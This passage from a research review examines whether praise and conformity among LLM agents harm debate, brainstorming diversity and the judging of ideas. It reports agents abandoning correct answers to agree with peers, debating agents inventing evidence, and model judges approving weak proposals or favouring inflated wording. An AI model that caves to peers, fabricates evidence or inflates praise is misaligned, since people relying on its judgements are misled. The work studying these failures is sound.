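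Li and colleagues define a collapse differently from Yao and colleagues. If a lone correct agent gives in to two wrong ones, Li and colleagues count the case among the 43 questions that the group never got right, not as a collapse. Their figures therefore show whether discussion makes the group's answer better or worse, but not how many correct objections agents abandon. In some of the corrections, a lone correct agent may have persuaded the other two.

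Models that reason at length before answering still showed both collapses and corrections. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium reasoning effort, collapses fell from 43 of 1,384 correct majorities to 33 of 1,491, and corrections fell from 78 of 488 wrong majorities to 49 of 402.

Li and colleagues also disagree with *The Cost of Consensus* about how well agents do when they work alone. In all eleven of their tests of reasoning models, agents that revised privately got fewer answers right than agents that debated, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies score ties. In a related set of 12 comparisons, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate when ties counted as wrong. With partial credit for ties, it ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. The studies also used different models and team sizes,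 so neither gives a general answer.

### When the task is to find faults

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models decide whether a response written by a language model contained an error. For example, a pair had to judge whether a mathematics problem written by a language model met all the stated requirements. This task is closer to reviewing a proposal than answering exam questions is.

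Different models tended to miss different errors. A pair that always went with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member. Pairs that sought consensus instead scored close to the average of their two members. When one model was much stronger, it gave up correct judgements to agree with its partner. In the transcripts, models repeated their partners' arguments almost word for word instead of checking independently. The study measured accuracy and repetition but did not measure praise.

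Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that seeking consensus loses information. Let M be everything the agents say, Φ(M) what remains after they drop their disagreements, and X₀ what a judge knows beforehand. If R is the error rate of an ideal judge, then

R(X₀, Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀, M)

An ideal judge ignores useless information, so extra information never increases its error rate. Dropping disagreements does increase it whenever some of them would have changed the judge's verdict. In the library example, a judge could safely ignore a compliment about someone's eye for detail, but a remark about Saturdays could change its view of the club.

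More disagreement helps only if the objections are informative, because a bad objection can mislead a real judge, unlike an ideal one. In the same experiments, agents that had to argue opposite sides invented evidence and overstated their claims, and they did worse than the stronger model alone.

### Trusting a lone voice

Agents in a real project often have different information, unlike agents taking an exam, who all see the same question. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments in which Claude models had to rely on what others told them, though neither experiment measured praise.

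In the first, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of the situation, and one lies at a fixed rate. The agent isn't told that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. When the rate of lying was higher, Claude Mythos 5 still chose routes with about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

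The second experiment is a "hidden profile" task, a design that psychologists also use with people. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties to buy, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but some agents also have private facts that together make the other option clearly better.

Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. Four agents voting at random would give it a majority of three or more 31% of the time, so discussion was of little use to most of these other groups. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty wasn't in understanding them.

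Making agents more sceptical in general would help in the scout task, where a report that doesn't fit with the others is often a lie and the listener should discount it. It would hurt in the hidden profile task, where a fact that doesn't fit with what the other agents say may decide the matter and the group should act on it.

Suppose an agent accepts a lone conflicting report with probability t, whether the report is true or false. It then decides correctly with probability t when the report is true and 1 − t when it is false. At t = 0.2, the agent judges 20% of true reports and 80% of false ones correctly. Raising t to 0.8 reverses the two figures, and their average stays at 50%.

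An agent can do better by asking why no other agent has made the same report. If two scouts disagree about the same road, at least one is wrong, and an agent can keep track of which scout has been wrong before. In the hidden profile task, the other agents never saw the private fact, so their agreement is no evidence against it. If agent A in the library example had read a survey showing that most local teenagers play sport on Saturdays, ten agents who hadn't read it could all call the homework club brilliant without making the survey any less likely to be right. Mythos 5's results of about 85% on both tasks suggest that models can learn to treat these two kinds of case differently.

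Anthropic reports how the groups voted, but not whether agents failed to mention their private facts or mentioned them and were ignored. An experimenter could check whether each decisive fact appears in the transcript. If these facts are usually missing, making the other agents less agreeable would help little, because they would have no objection to consider.

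## What happens to the range and quality of ideas when agents brainstorm together?

Groups of agents that work on the same topic tend to come up with similar ideas, and adding agents to each group barely widens the range. It's less clear that discussion causes this, since some kinds of discussion widen the range. The experiments in this section mostly measure how similar ideas are and how highly a language model rates them. None of them measures praise directly, and the closest measure is one count of deferential openings.

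### Counting distinct ideas

The largest study is *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who had pairs of models look for errors. Chen and Tong's team collected more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents, so they needed a way to estimate how many different ideas a large set contains.

Their main measure is the Vendi score, which gives an effective number of distinct ideas. A program turns each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar each pair of proposals is, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarities between n proposals form a table with n rows and n columns. The program divides this table by n and finds its eigenvalues, λ, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the set is spread over independent themes. The score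 is then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If all the proposals are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If n proposals are entirely unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n, and the score is n. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 ideas. At a similarity of 0.9, they count as about 1.2.

The Vendi score is better for comparing sets of proposals than for counting the distinct ideas in one set. Proposals on one topic share a lot of vocabulary, and 50 of them would score only about 3.5 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8. Chen and colleagues checked the comparisons by asking five doctoral students in AI which of two sets was more varied, and the majority agreed with the score 87% of the time.

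Each session in the study produced a single proposal, so the score measures how much the proposals differed across sessions, not how many ideas the agents considered within a session. In the library example, this is like asking 50 separate pairs of agents for one plan each and counting the different plans. A pair that inflated its homework club with an app and a gold tier would lower the score only if other pairs had also settled on homework clubs.

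### Five kinds of group

In the main comparison, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, and one of them wrote a proposal in the fifth. The topics were 20 areas of machine learning, such as robotics and causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of group and ran 50 sessions per topic for each kind, which produced 1,000 proposals per kind. DeepSeek-V3 also graded 60 proposals from each kind on a scale of 1 to 10.

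| Group | Agents | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Vertical | A senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a student | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Naive | Three researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
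| Interdisciplinary | Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were the most varied and scored lowest on overall quality, though highest on workability. The interdisciplinary experts' proposals were the least varied and had the highest overall quality. If mutual praise was narrowing the experts' range, it wasn't lowering their proposals' grades. Range and quality did not consistently trade off, because the naive groups were second lowest on both.

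The quality scores are hard to trust, since one model graded its own work. The scores also closely match the instructions each group received. In the vertical and interdisciplinary groups, the researchers told the agent writing the proposal to go beyond the discussion and add something novel, and these groups got the highest marks for novelty. They told the students not to write beyond their experience. The judge also probably read proposals one at a time, so it could have rated an idea as novel even if ten other sessions had proposed something similar.

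The instructions may also explain why the interdisciplinary proposals were so alike. These groups always had an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic, and the proposal had to combine all three fields. A proposal about robotics and one about learning theory would therefore both bring in biology and medicine. "Multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in the titles. The 924 interdisciplinary titles contained only 729 different words, compared with 958 in 632 of the students' titles.

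The Vendi scores in the table pool all 20 topics. When Chen and colleagues scored each topic separately and averaged the results, the students scored about 2.8 and the interdisciplinary experts about 2.2. This put the students 25% ahead, compared with 74% on the pooled scores. A drop like this would be expected if much of the pooled gap came from instructions that made ideas on different topics resemble each other.

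Chen and colleagues suggest a different cause, sycophancy. They write that junior agents under a leader "likely succumb to sycophancy" and describe the interdisciplinary groups as caught in a "Sycophancy Trap". But they varied the agents' roles, not their sycophancy, so the comparison can't show that sycophancy narrowed the range of ideas.

### Seniority and group size

Seniority alone doesn't explain the results either. In follow-up tests with DeepSeek-V3, Chen and colleagues kept the form of discussion the same and changed the agents' roles. This time the agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing juniors, on average across the 20 topics.

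| Form of discussion | Senior researchers | Junior researchers or students |
|---|---|---|
| Flat discussion among equals | 3.02 | 2.89 |
| Open discussion, with the full history visible to every agent | 3.13 | 2.24 |
| Agents write alone first, then discuss | 2.67 | 2.20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows the range of ideas only when it comes with a hierarchy. This explanation fits their leader-led groups better than their interdisciplinary groups, whose instructions describe three experienced researchers but put none of them in charge.

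The paper's numbers conflict even for the leader-led groups, which averaged 2.29 per topic. One comparison gives the naive groups 3.09, which would mean that adding a leader narrowed the range. But the differences reported in another comparison imply that the same naive groups scored about 1.66, which would mean that adding a leader widened it. The pooled scores in the first table also put the leader-led groups ahead of the naive ones.

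The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. More randomness should normally give more varied proposals, but the naive groups scored 3.39 at a temperature of 0.3, 3.09 at 0.7 and 3.45 at 1.0, and the leader-led groups also scored lowest at 0.7. The results for 0.7 came from earlier runs, so something else may have changed between the batches. If so, a difference of 0.3 between two kinds of group might not mean much.

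The findings on group size are more consistent. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average score rose about 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32, and it rose on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but most of that fall comes from dividing by more agents. Every group handed in one proposal regardless of its size, so there was no strong reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the variety of three. The small rise in the total is more informative, because it suggests that four more copies of the same model add very little range.

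### Do the agents need to talk less?

If agents narrow each other's thinking, their ideas should be more varied when they write them down before reading anyone else's. Chen and colleagues tested this with the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which people write alone before discussing. They say it consistently leads to more varied ideas.

The results were mixed. Groups whose agents wrote alone first started with the most varied ideas. But when the agents played senior researchers, these groups' final proposals scored lower than those from open discussion on all 20 topics. When they played students, there was no clear difference. With GPT-5.1 playing interdisciplinary experts, groups scored 1.66 in the standard discussion, 2.53 when they wrote alone first and 2.82 in open discussion. The paper describes both the standard and the open discussion as agents speaking in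 turn, so it's unclear why their scores differ so much.

With each round of discussion, the agents' ideas shifted less but became more spread out. Chen and colleagues interpret this as agents agreeing on a general direction and then exploring around it. The Global Data Mosaic in the AI Village developed similarly, with more and more features around a single scavenger hunt. A measure of spread within a session could make such a conversation look more diverse than it was.

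### What the agents wrote to each other

The published excerpts from the transcripts show only a little praise. In a leader-led session on neuroscience, the leader thanked both collaborators for their "insightful contributions" before giving them new assignments. One collaborator began with "Building on Collaborator 1's point", and neither collaborator proposed another direction. In a session on reinforcement learning, a collaborator described a "fascinating tension" between two methods, which compliments the subject rather than another agent.

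Chen and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate what they call polite consensus collapse. To qualify, a session must contain no objections and no questions that the leader hadn't already raised, and the final proposal must recombine the leader's original assignments. The definition doesn't require praise, so a session in which obedient agents never praised each other would also qualify.

The researchers also found that collaborators opened messages with deferential phrases in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and used phrases such as "I disagree" or "I'm not convinced" in fewer than 1%. The list of deferential phrases combines compliments, such as "Excellent point" and "Great insight", with ordinary connecting phrases, such as "Building on" and "Following". The instructions told collaborators to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, so many of these openings may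 only reflect those instructions. Without a figure for the student groups, we can't tell whether the groups with more varied ideas were less deferential.

There was also little conversation in which a praise loop could develop. The two collaborators in a leader-led session wrote an average of 337 words between them, or about two messages, while the students wrote 1,203 words in about five. New messages differed from earlier ones by about the same amount in both kinds of group. The collaborators stayed closer to the leader's opening message than the students did to the first student's (average similarity 0.63 versus 0.44). But the leader used that message to assign subjects to discuss, so an agent could not move far from it without ignoring its assignment.

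In a separate test, GPT-4o mini rated how critical each message was. The researchers told it that most cooperative conversations between models "tend to be sycophantic" and should score between 3 and 5 out of 10, so low ratings aren't independent evidence of sycophancy. The ratings can still help compare one form of discussion with another.

### Would the agents have had the same ideas anyway?

Copies of a model may come up with similar ideas before they communicate. Anthropic saw this in a writers' workshop, where it asked Claude agents to write short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, and critique each other's work. In several separate runs, agents called their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs couldn't read each other's messages, so neither praise nor any other discussion between them can explain the shared title.

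Similar coincidences appeared in other experiments. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half of them built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in that group could have told each other their plans and chosen different projects.

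Different models may also think alike. Chen and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, among the evidence that language models converge on the same range of ideas however people prompt them. If so, the ideas from a group of several companies' models would vary less than its membership suggests.

*Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (Straub, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that compared agents working apart with agents working together. Pairs of GPT-4.1 agents were asked how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals, and each agent contributed 15 ideas. The researchers clustered the ideas by meaning and measured how well the clusters separated one agent's ideas from the other's. A score of 1 means the agents' ideas were completely separate, and 0.5 means the clusters gave no clue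 to which agent had written which idea.

Two agents without special roles scored 0.53 both when they worked apart and when they worked together. Their ideas were already mixed when they worked apart, so discussion could hardly mix them further. Two agents given the roles of dentist and iOS engineer scored 0.80 apart and 0.70 together, which suggests that discussion brought their ideas closer. This evidence is weaker than that from the 10,000 proposals, since the researchers asked a single question and the pairs produced only 30 ideas at a time.

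Chen and colleagues also tried groups in which DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one agent. Mixed groups of students averaged 3.40 across the 20 topics, compared with 2.76 for all-DeepSeek groups, and scored higher on 19 topics. This supports the idea that copies of one model share a limited range. It doesn't rule out sycophancy, because different models might challenge each other more readily, and the researchers didn't count challenges in these groups.

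Mixed student groups had a Vendi score of only 2.64 in a smaller test on five topics. But that test used 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, and smaller sets get lower Vendi scores even when their proposals are equally similar. If every pair of proposals had a similarity of 0.8, 50 proposals would score about 3.5 and 25 would score about 3.0. The same test may therefore understate the benefit for mixed groups of interdisciplinary experts, which scored 2.94, up from 2.20 with DeepSeek alone.

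The researchers conclude that variety is lost mainly because of how the agents interact. But they acknowledge that GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range across the roles and forms of discussion they tried, and that a model's training could cause this by itself. Their main comparison doesn't include agents working alone, so it doesn't show how varied the ideas would have been without interaction.

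### How praise and shared taste could combine

Shared taste and mutual praise could also reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of agent pairs first think of a homework club, and 10% first think of each of four unrelated ideas. If every pair praises and keeps its first idea, the effective number of plans is about 3.4. If criticism instead leads half of the homework-club pairs to switch, evenly among the other four ideas, the club's share drops to 30%, each of the others rises to 17.5%, and the effective number rises to about 4.9.

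In this toy calculation, praise keeps the range narrow by protecting the most common first idea. If the first ideas had been spread evenly, the effective number would be 5, and praise would not reduce it. So a developer who saw a narrow range of plans couldn't tell from the score alone whether the cause was the agents' taste, their reluctance to criticise, or both.

### Experiments in which the range widened

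Criticism did widen the range of ideas in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o mini suggest research ideas on seven AI topics, critique them and revise them. They tested ten versions of this process, with 700 ideas from each, and measured the share that remained after a program removed near-duplicates.

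| Process | Share of ideas that weren't duplicates |
|---|---|
| No critique | 69% |
| One round of critique and revision | 77% |
| Two rounds | 80% |
| Three rounds | 85% |
| Four rounds | 86% |
| Three critics at once, one revision | 80% |

Four rounds of critique cut the share of duplicate ideas from 31% to 14%. The same model played every part, so its ideas weren't fixed from the start. Some of the drop may be superficial, since revised ideas probably contain more detail, and a program that compares texts could count two versions of the same idea as different if their details differ.

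Critique after the first round did little to improve quality. GPT-4 compared ideas from each process with ideas from a version that had one round of self-critique, so two equally good processes would each supply half of the top-ranked ideas. The process with three rounds supplied 52% of the top 10 and 47% of the top 20. A critic with a specialty, such as physics, produced the best result, 55% of the top 10, but barely changed the share of duplicates. When the agent that proposed and revised the ideas had the specialty instead, 81% of its ideas weren't duplicates, but it supplied only 45% of the top 10. Ueda and colleagues say that varied critics make ideas more feasible, but GPT-4 judged which ideas were better overall, not how feasible they were.

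In the experiment by Straub and colleagues, working together didn't reduce the number of themes each agent covered. The researchers reported the spread of themes as entropy, which converts into an effective number of themes in much the same way as the Vendi score. Agents without special roles covered about 7.7 themes alone and 7.9 together. Agents in the roles of a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer covered about 5.7 alone and 5.8 together. The specialists' spread was narrower partly because the researchers sorted the specialists' ideas into eight themes and the generalists' ideas into ten.

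The doctor and the engineer nevertheless got higher marks for novelty and depth, and they did best when they worked apart first and then together. GPT-5 gave these marks while playing four judges, including a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, so the judges may have favoured ideas in their own fields.

There is also some evidence that teams can outperform single agents. In VirSci, a 2025 system by Su and colleagues, "virtual scientists" with different backgrounds refine research proposals together. Ueda and colleagues describe it as outperforming single-agent systems. Comparing whole systems can't show whether the gain comes from the different backgrounds or the extra rounds of revision.

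Agents that can talk may also divide up a search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and share a forum. They found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21, and only 12 flaws were found by both. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of talking because the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to look in the core code. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. Still, the agents in the group specialised in different kinds of flaw. They also reviewed each other's findings, and an arbiter agent accepted only flaws that were real and new. A brainstorming group usually has no such check, so an agent can repeat an idea and still be praised for it.

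Most of these quality scores are also opinions about ideas that nobody has tried. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools, that generated ideas often look promising but weaken once someone implements them. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, the games were consistently bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Making one agent the chief executive didn't improve the games much.

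### Testing praise directly

Chen, Ueda, Straub and their colleagues all changed the agents' roles or the order of their work, but not how warmly the agents treated each other. Yao and colleagues came closer when they told debating agents to make others feel good about their ideas, but they measured answers to exam questions. Their instructions could have made agents more willing to give in as well as more complimentary.

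A cleaner experiment would leave the agents' instructions unchanged and extend the test for a praise loop to whole sessions, removing compliments in some and adding them in others. Each version would need about 50 sessions per topic, all run at the same time because scores may shift between batches. The experiment would also need 50 proposals from agents working alone.

The most important measures would be the Vendi score across sessions, which would show whether praise makes groups settle on the same ideas, and the number of separate proposals within each session, which would show whether praise stops a group from looking for alternatives. If the groups without compliments scored no higher than the others on either measure, praise wouldn't be narrowing the range of ideas. If the single agents' proposals were as alike as the groups', the similarity would probably come from the model itself,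 and making the agents less friendly would be unlikely to fix it.

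## Does praise harm the making of ideas, or only the choice among them?

Praise could harm both the making of ideas and the choice among them, but the case is stronger for the choice. Experiments on people give only weak support for holding back criticism while a group produces ideas. When the group chooses, inflated ratings can let weak ideas through and hide the difference between good and better ones. Language models tend to approve too many weak research proposals, but the experiments showing this measured scores and verdicts, not praise between agents.

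### The case for holding back criticism

Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, gave groups four rules: don't criticise, welcome wild ideas, produce as many ideas as possible, and combine and improve on what others suggest. He thought that even a hint of criticism inhibits imagination, according to The Aquila Report's *Groupthink the brainstorming myth*. Groups could judge their ideas later, when they had more to choose from.

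On this view, agents that welcome every suggestion are brainstorming properly. In the library example, agent B builds on the homework club idea without criticising it, as Osborn recommended. If B had asked about Saturdays in its first message, the agents might never have thought of asking local shops for sponsorship.

But Osborn's rules don't ask for praise. B could have followed them by ignoring the club and suggesting something else, such as a recording studio. Calling the club brilliant is a judgement, and Osborn wanted people to put off judging at this stage. The library agents also neglect the rule about quantity and never hold the later session in which someone looks for faults.

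### Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested group brainstorming by comparing the ideas of groups that talk with the pooled ideas, minus duplicates, of the same number of people working alone. The groups usually do worse. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, a review, describes overwhelming evidence that they produce fewer ideas and fewer good ones. *Ideals Can Conflict*, a blog post, quotes an account of one comparison in which students working alone found roughly twice as many solutions as brainstorming groups. Judges also rated the solo students' solutions as more feasible and effective.

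Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments on three possible causes of this loss. People might leave the work to others (free riding), worry about what others think of them (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). In the first experiment, participants who expected to be assessed personally produced more than those who expected their group to be assessed as a whole, but whether they worked alone or in a group still made a major difference. So free riding couldn't be the whole explanation, and Diehl and Stroebe identified production blocking as the main cause.

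This weakens Osborn's argument, because a ban on criticism addresses evaluation apprehension but not blocking. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl reported that even the best remedies for blocking only raised people's output to what they would have achieved alone. They suggest that people keep believing in group brainstorming because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

In *The liberating role of conflict in group creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues (2003) compared groups given the traditional instruction not to criticise, groups encouraged to debate and even criticise, and groups given no specific instructions. Both kinds of instruction had some value, but encouraging debate generally worked better, in the United States and in France. According to the account quoted in *Ideals Can Conflict*, 265 female students worked in teams of five, and the debating teams produced about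 20% more ideas. Teams told not to criticise did slightly better than teams with no instructions.

The result is evidence against the claim that criticism suppresses ideas, but it doesn't test the effect of praise, because the debating teams may have complimented each other as often as the other teams did. The 20% gain is also small compared with the twofold advantage of working alone, so a team that wants more ideas might do better to split up than to argue. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

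### Which findings could apply to agents?

Osborn's main reason for banning criticism doesn't apply to agents, which have no reputation to protect and, as far as anyone knows, don't feel embarrassed. Harsh criticism could still make their proposals more cautious, since models tend to match the tone of what they read. An experimenter could test this by giving agents the same objection in either a harsh or a neutral tone and counting the unusual ideas that follow.

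Production blocking doesn't carry over to agents in its usual form either. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that waiting to speak interferes with a person's thinking, and they tested this by simulating the delays for individuals at computer terminals. An agent in an ordinary group chat starts thinking only when its turn comes, with the earlier messages already in its context.

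But when agents have a limited number of turns, praise can take up turns they could have used for ideas, so they produce fewer ideas even if no one overrates them. After Evan Ratliff's agents used up $30 of credit by continuing to talk after he had logged off, he and his adviser gave each agent a fixed number of turns per meeting. Science News reports that the agents often wasted these turns complimenting each other.

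The benefit of debate could carry over from people to agents, because an objection gives an agent something new to respond to. The Aquila Report says debate helps people because dissent makes them engage more fully with others' work and reassess their own views. An agent that reads "most teenagers play sport on Saturdays" has a reason to suggest another day or another plan, but "brilliant" gives it no reason to change anything. Ueda and colleagues found fewer duplicate ideas after rounds of critique, which fits this explanation.

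The advantage of working alone is also worth testing on agents, since developers can easily run several copies separately and pool their ideas. But people who have more ideas don't necessarily choose a good one. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) describes how research moved from counting ideas to studying how people select them, and reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

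### How praise can distort ratings

Suppose a group rates three ideas at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and goes ahead with any idea that scores at least 6. Only the last one passes. If praise adds three points to every rating, the scores become 6, 8 and 10. The order hasn't changed, but all three ideas now pass.

Inflating every rating equally therefore does no harm if the group takes its top-rated idea, but it does if the group approves or rejects each idea separately. With just one plan, the library agents can only decide whether it is good enough, and inflation distorts that decision.

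Inflation can change a ranking if it raises some scores more than others. Agents might raise the score of their own idea for a homework club from 5 to 8 and leave a librarian's better suggestion at 7. Even uniform inflation can hide differences if the scale has a maximum. On a ten-point scale, a three-point bonus would put ideas that deserve 8 and 9 both at 10, and the group could no longer tell from the scores which was better.

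Praise may also compress ratings, by raising weak ideas more than strong ones. Suppose that two ideas have true merits of 6 and 8, and that each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the ratings then averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the better idea gets the higher rating is

Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 92%

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. If praise lifts the average ratings to 8.8 and 9.2, the gap shrinks to 0.4, and the chance falls to Φ(0.4 / √2), or about 61%. The group would do only a little better by reading the ratings than by tossing a coin.

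This result depends on the errors staying the same size. If praise shrank the errors fivefold as well, the better idea would still come first 92% of the time. Compression does harm when it shrinks the differences in merit but not the errors, for example because an agent's choice between "brilliant" and "inspired" is largely arbitrary.

Some evidence points to compression of about this size. When Vennemeyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with simulated users, observed praise rose only about 18% as much as warranted praise, compared with 20% in the calculation. But they didn't test whether a reader could still use the praise to pick out the better contributions.

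Averaging many ratings would help if their errors were independent. With 25 ratings per idea, the chance of picking the better one would return to 92% even with a gap of 0.4. But copies of one model probably make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 ratings would raise the chance from 61% to only about 65%.

### Language models as judges of ideas

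In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reject weak research proposals before anyone carries them out. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They classed each proposal as weak or sound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models then judged each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that included an instruction to reject anything not clearly strong. The table shows the share of proposals that each model approved.

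| Model | Weak, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Weak, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved about three-quarters of the weak proposals. A stricter prompt lowered approvals by 54 percentage points for weak proposals and 56 points for sound ones. If the models had merely been too generous, it should have removed mainly weak proposals. Given equal numbers of each, the average model would have been right about 59% of the time with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. So most of the models had trouble telling weak proposals from sound ones, and the stricter prompt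 didn't fix that. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, from about 63% to 69%, so generosity seems to have been a larger part of its problem.

The labels aren't perfect, because the conference reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. The models approved 64.8% of the ones these researchers considered unsound, so the reviewers' access to results explains only part of the disagreement.

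Enthusiastic wording can also affect a judge. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, prepared 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some versions kept the content and added grand claims about novelty and impact, while others kept the persuasive language and removed the substance. Four general-purpose models scored a strong, plainly worded idea above a weak, persuasively worded one in only 55% of comparisons. Ji and colleagues counted ties as failures, so the weak idea did not necessarily score higher in the other 45%.

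The judges differed in how often they scored the stronger idea higher. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B did so 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 1% of the time. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, compressed its scores to an extreme degree. When it received literature from the idea's field, changes in style barely affected its scores, but it never scored the stronger idea higher. A judge can therefore seem unaffected by flattery just because it gives everything nearly the same score.

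Rewording also changed which ideas made the shortlist, altering about 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since human checkers found that the most heavily hyped versions preserved the original substance only 87.5% of the time. The experiment involved no conversation between agents, but it suggests how praise could influence a judge that never sees the agents' conversation. If the library agents write in their final proposal that the plan is a model for libraries everywhere, the judge will read their praise as part of the plan.

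*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. Two systems each produced 100 ideas about AI, one after reading earlier papers and the other given only a topic. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two sets almost identical average scores of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Yet 81% of the ideas from the system that read papers closely resembled at least one later paper, compared with 42% from the other system. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework that resembled none of the later papers.

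Among the ideas from the system that read papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29) on Jiang's measure, which also gave credit for citations and publication at a leading conference. This is partly due to how the measure works, because a highly original idea may resemble no paper and score zero. Another weakness is that the model writing the ideas was trained on text up to December 2023, six months into the period the later papers covered. It may have remembered some of those papers, though both systems used the same model.

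A model judge may also favour text written by the same model. *IdeaScientist* (2026) lists this among the known faults of model judges, along with disagreement between judges and a bias toward certain styles. It would be a problem for agents that choose among their own proposals. But Germani and Spitale found only a slight preference when models rated short statements, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

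### When models reviewed papers by AI

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference had models judge other models' work. AI agents had to be the main authors of every paper, though people could be co-authors. Three models reviewed all 253 complete submissions and scored them from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews.

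| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, so the gap of almost two points between GPT-5's and Gemini's average scores presumably reflects differences between the models. With a pass mark of 4, the average paper would pass on Gemini's scores and fall well short on GPT-5's. Because the organisers averaged the three models' scores, the typical paper's final score was about 0.6 points higher than if Gemini had scored as low as GPT-5. There was moderate agreement between the models' scores on which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48.

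Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". Its human reviewer suspected that the experiments were incomplete or that the authors had shown only the positive results. The models also found real faults. All three pointed out that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents, and one pointed out that the text and a table gave different values for the same statistic.

GPT-5 was the strictest reviewer even though models from OpenAI's GPT series contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, so these results don't suggest that models are always lenient toward AI authors. The reviewers read each paper once and had no exchange with its authors, so a praise loop couldn't develop. The comparison with people is also biased, because it covers only papers that the models had scored highly. Some of those scores were probably high by luck, which would make the models look more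 generous than they are.

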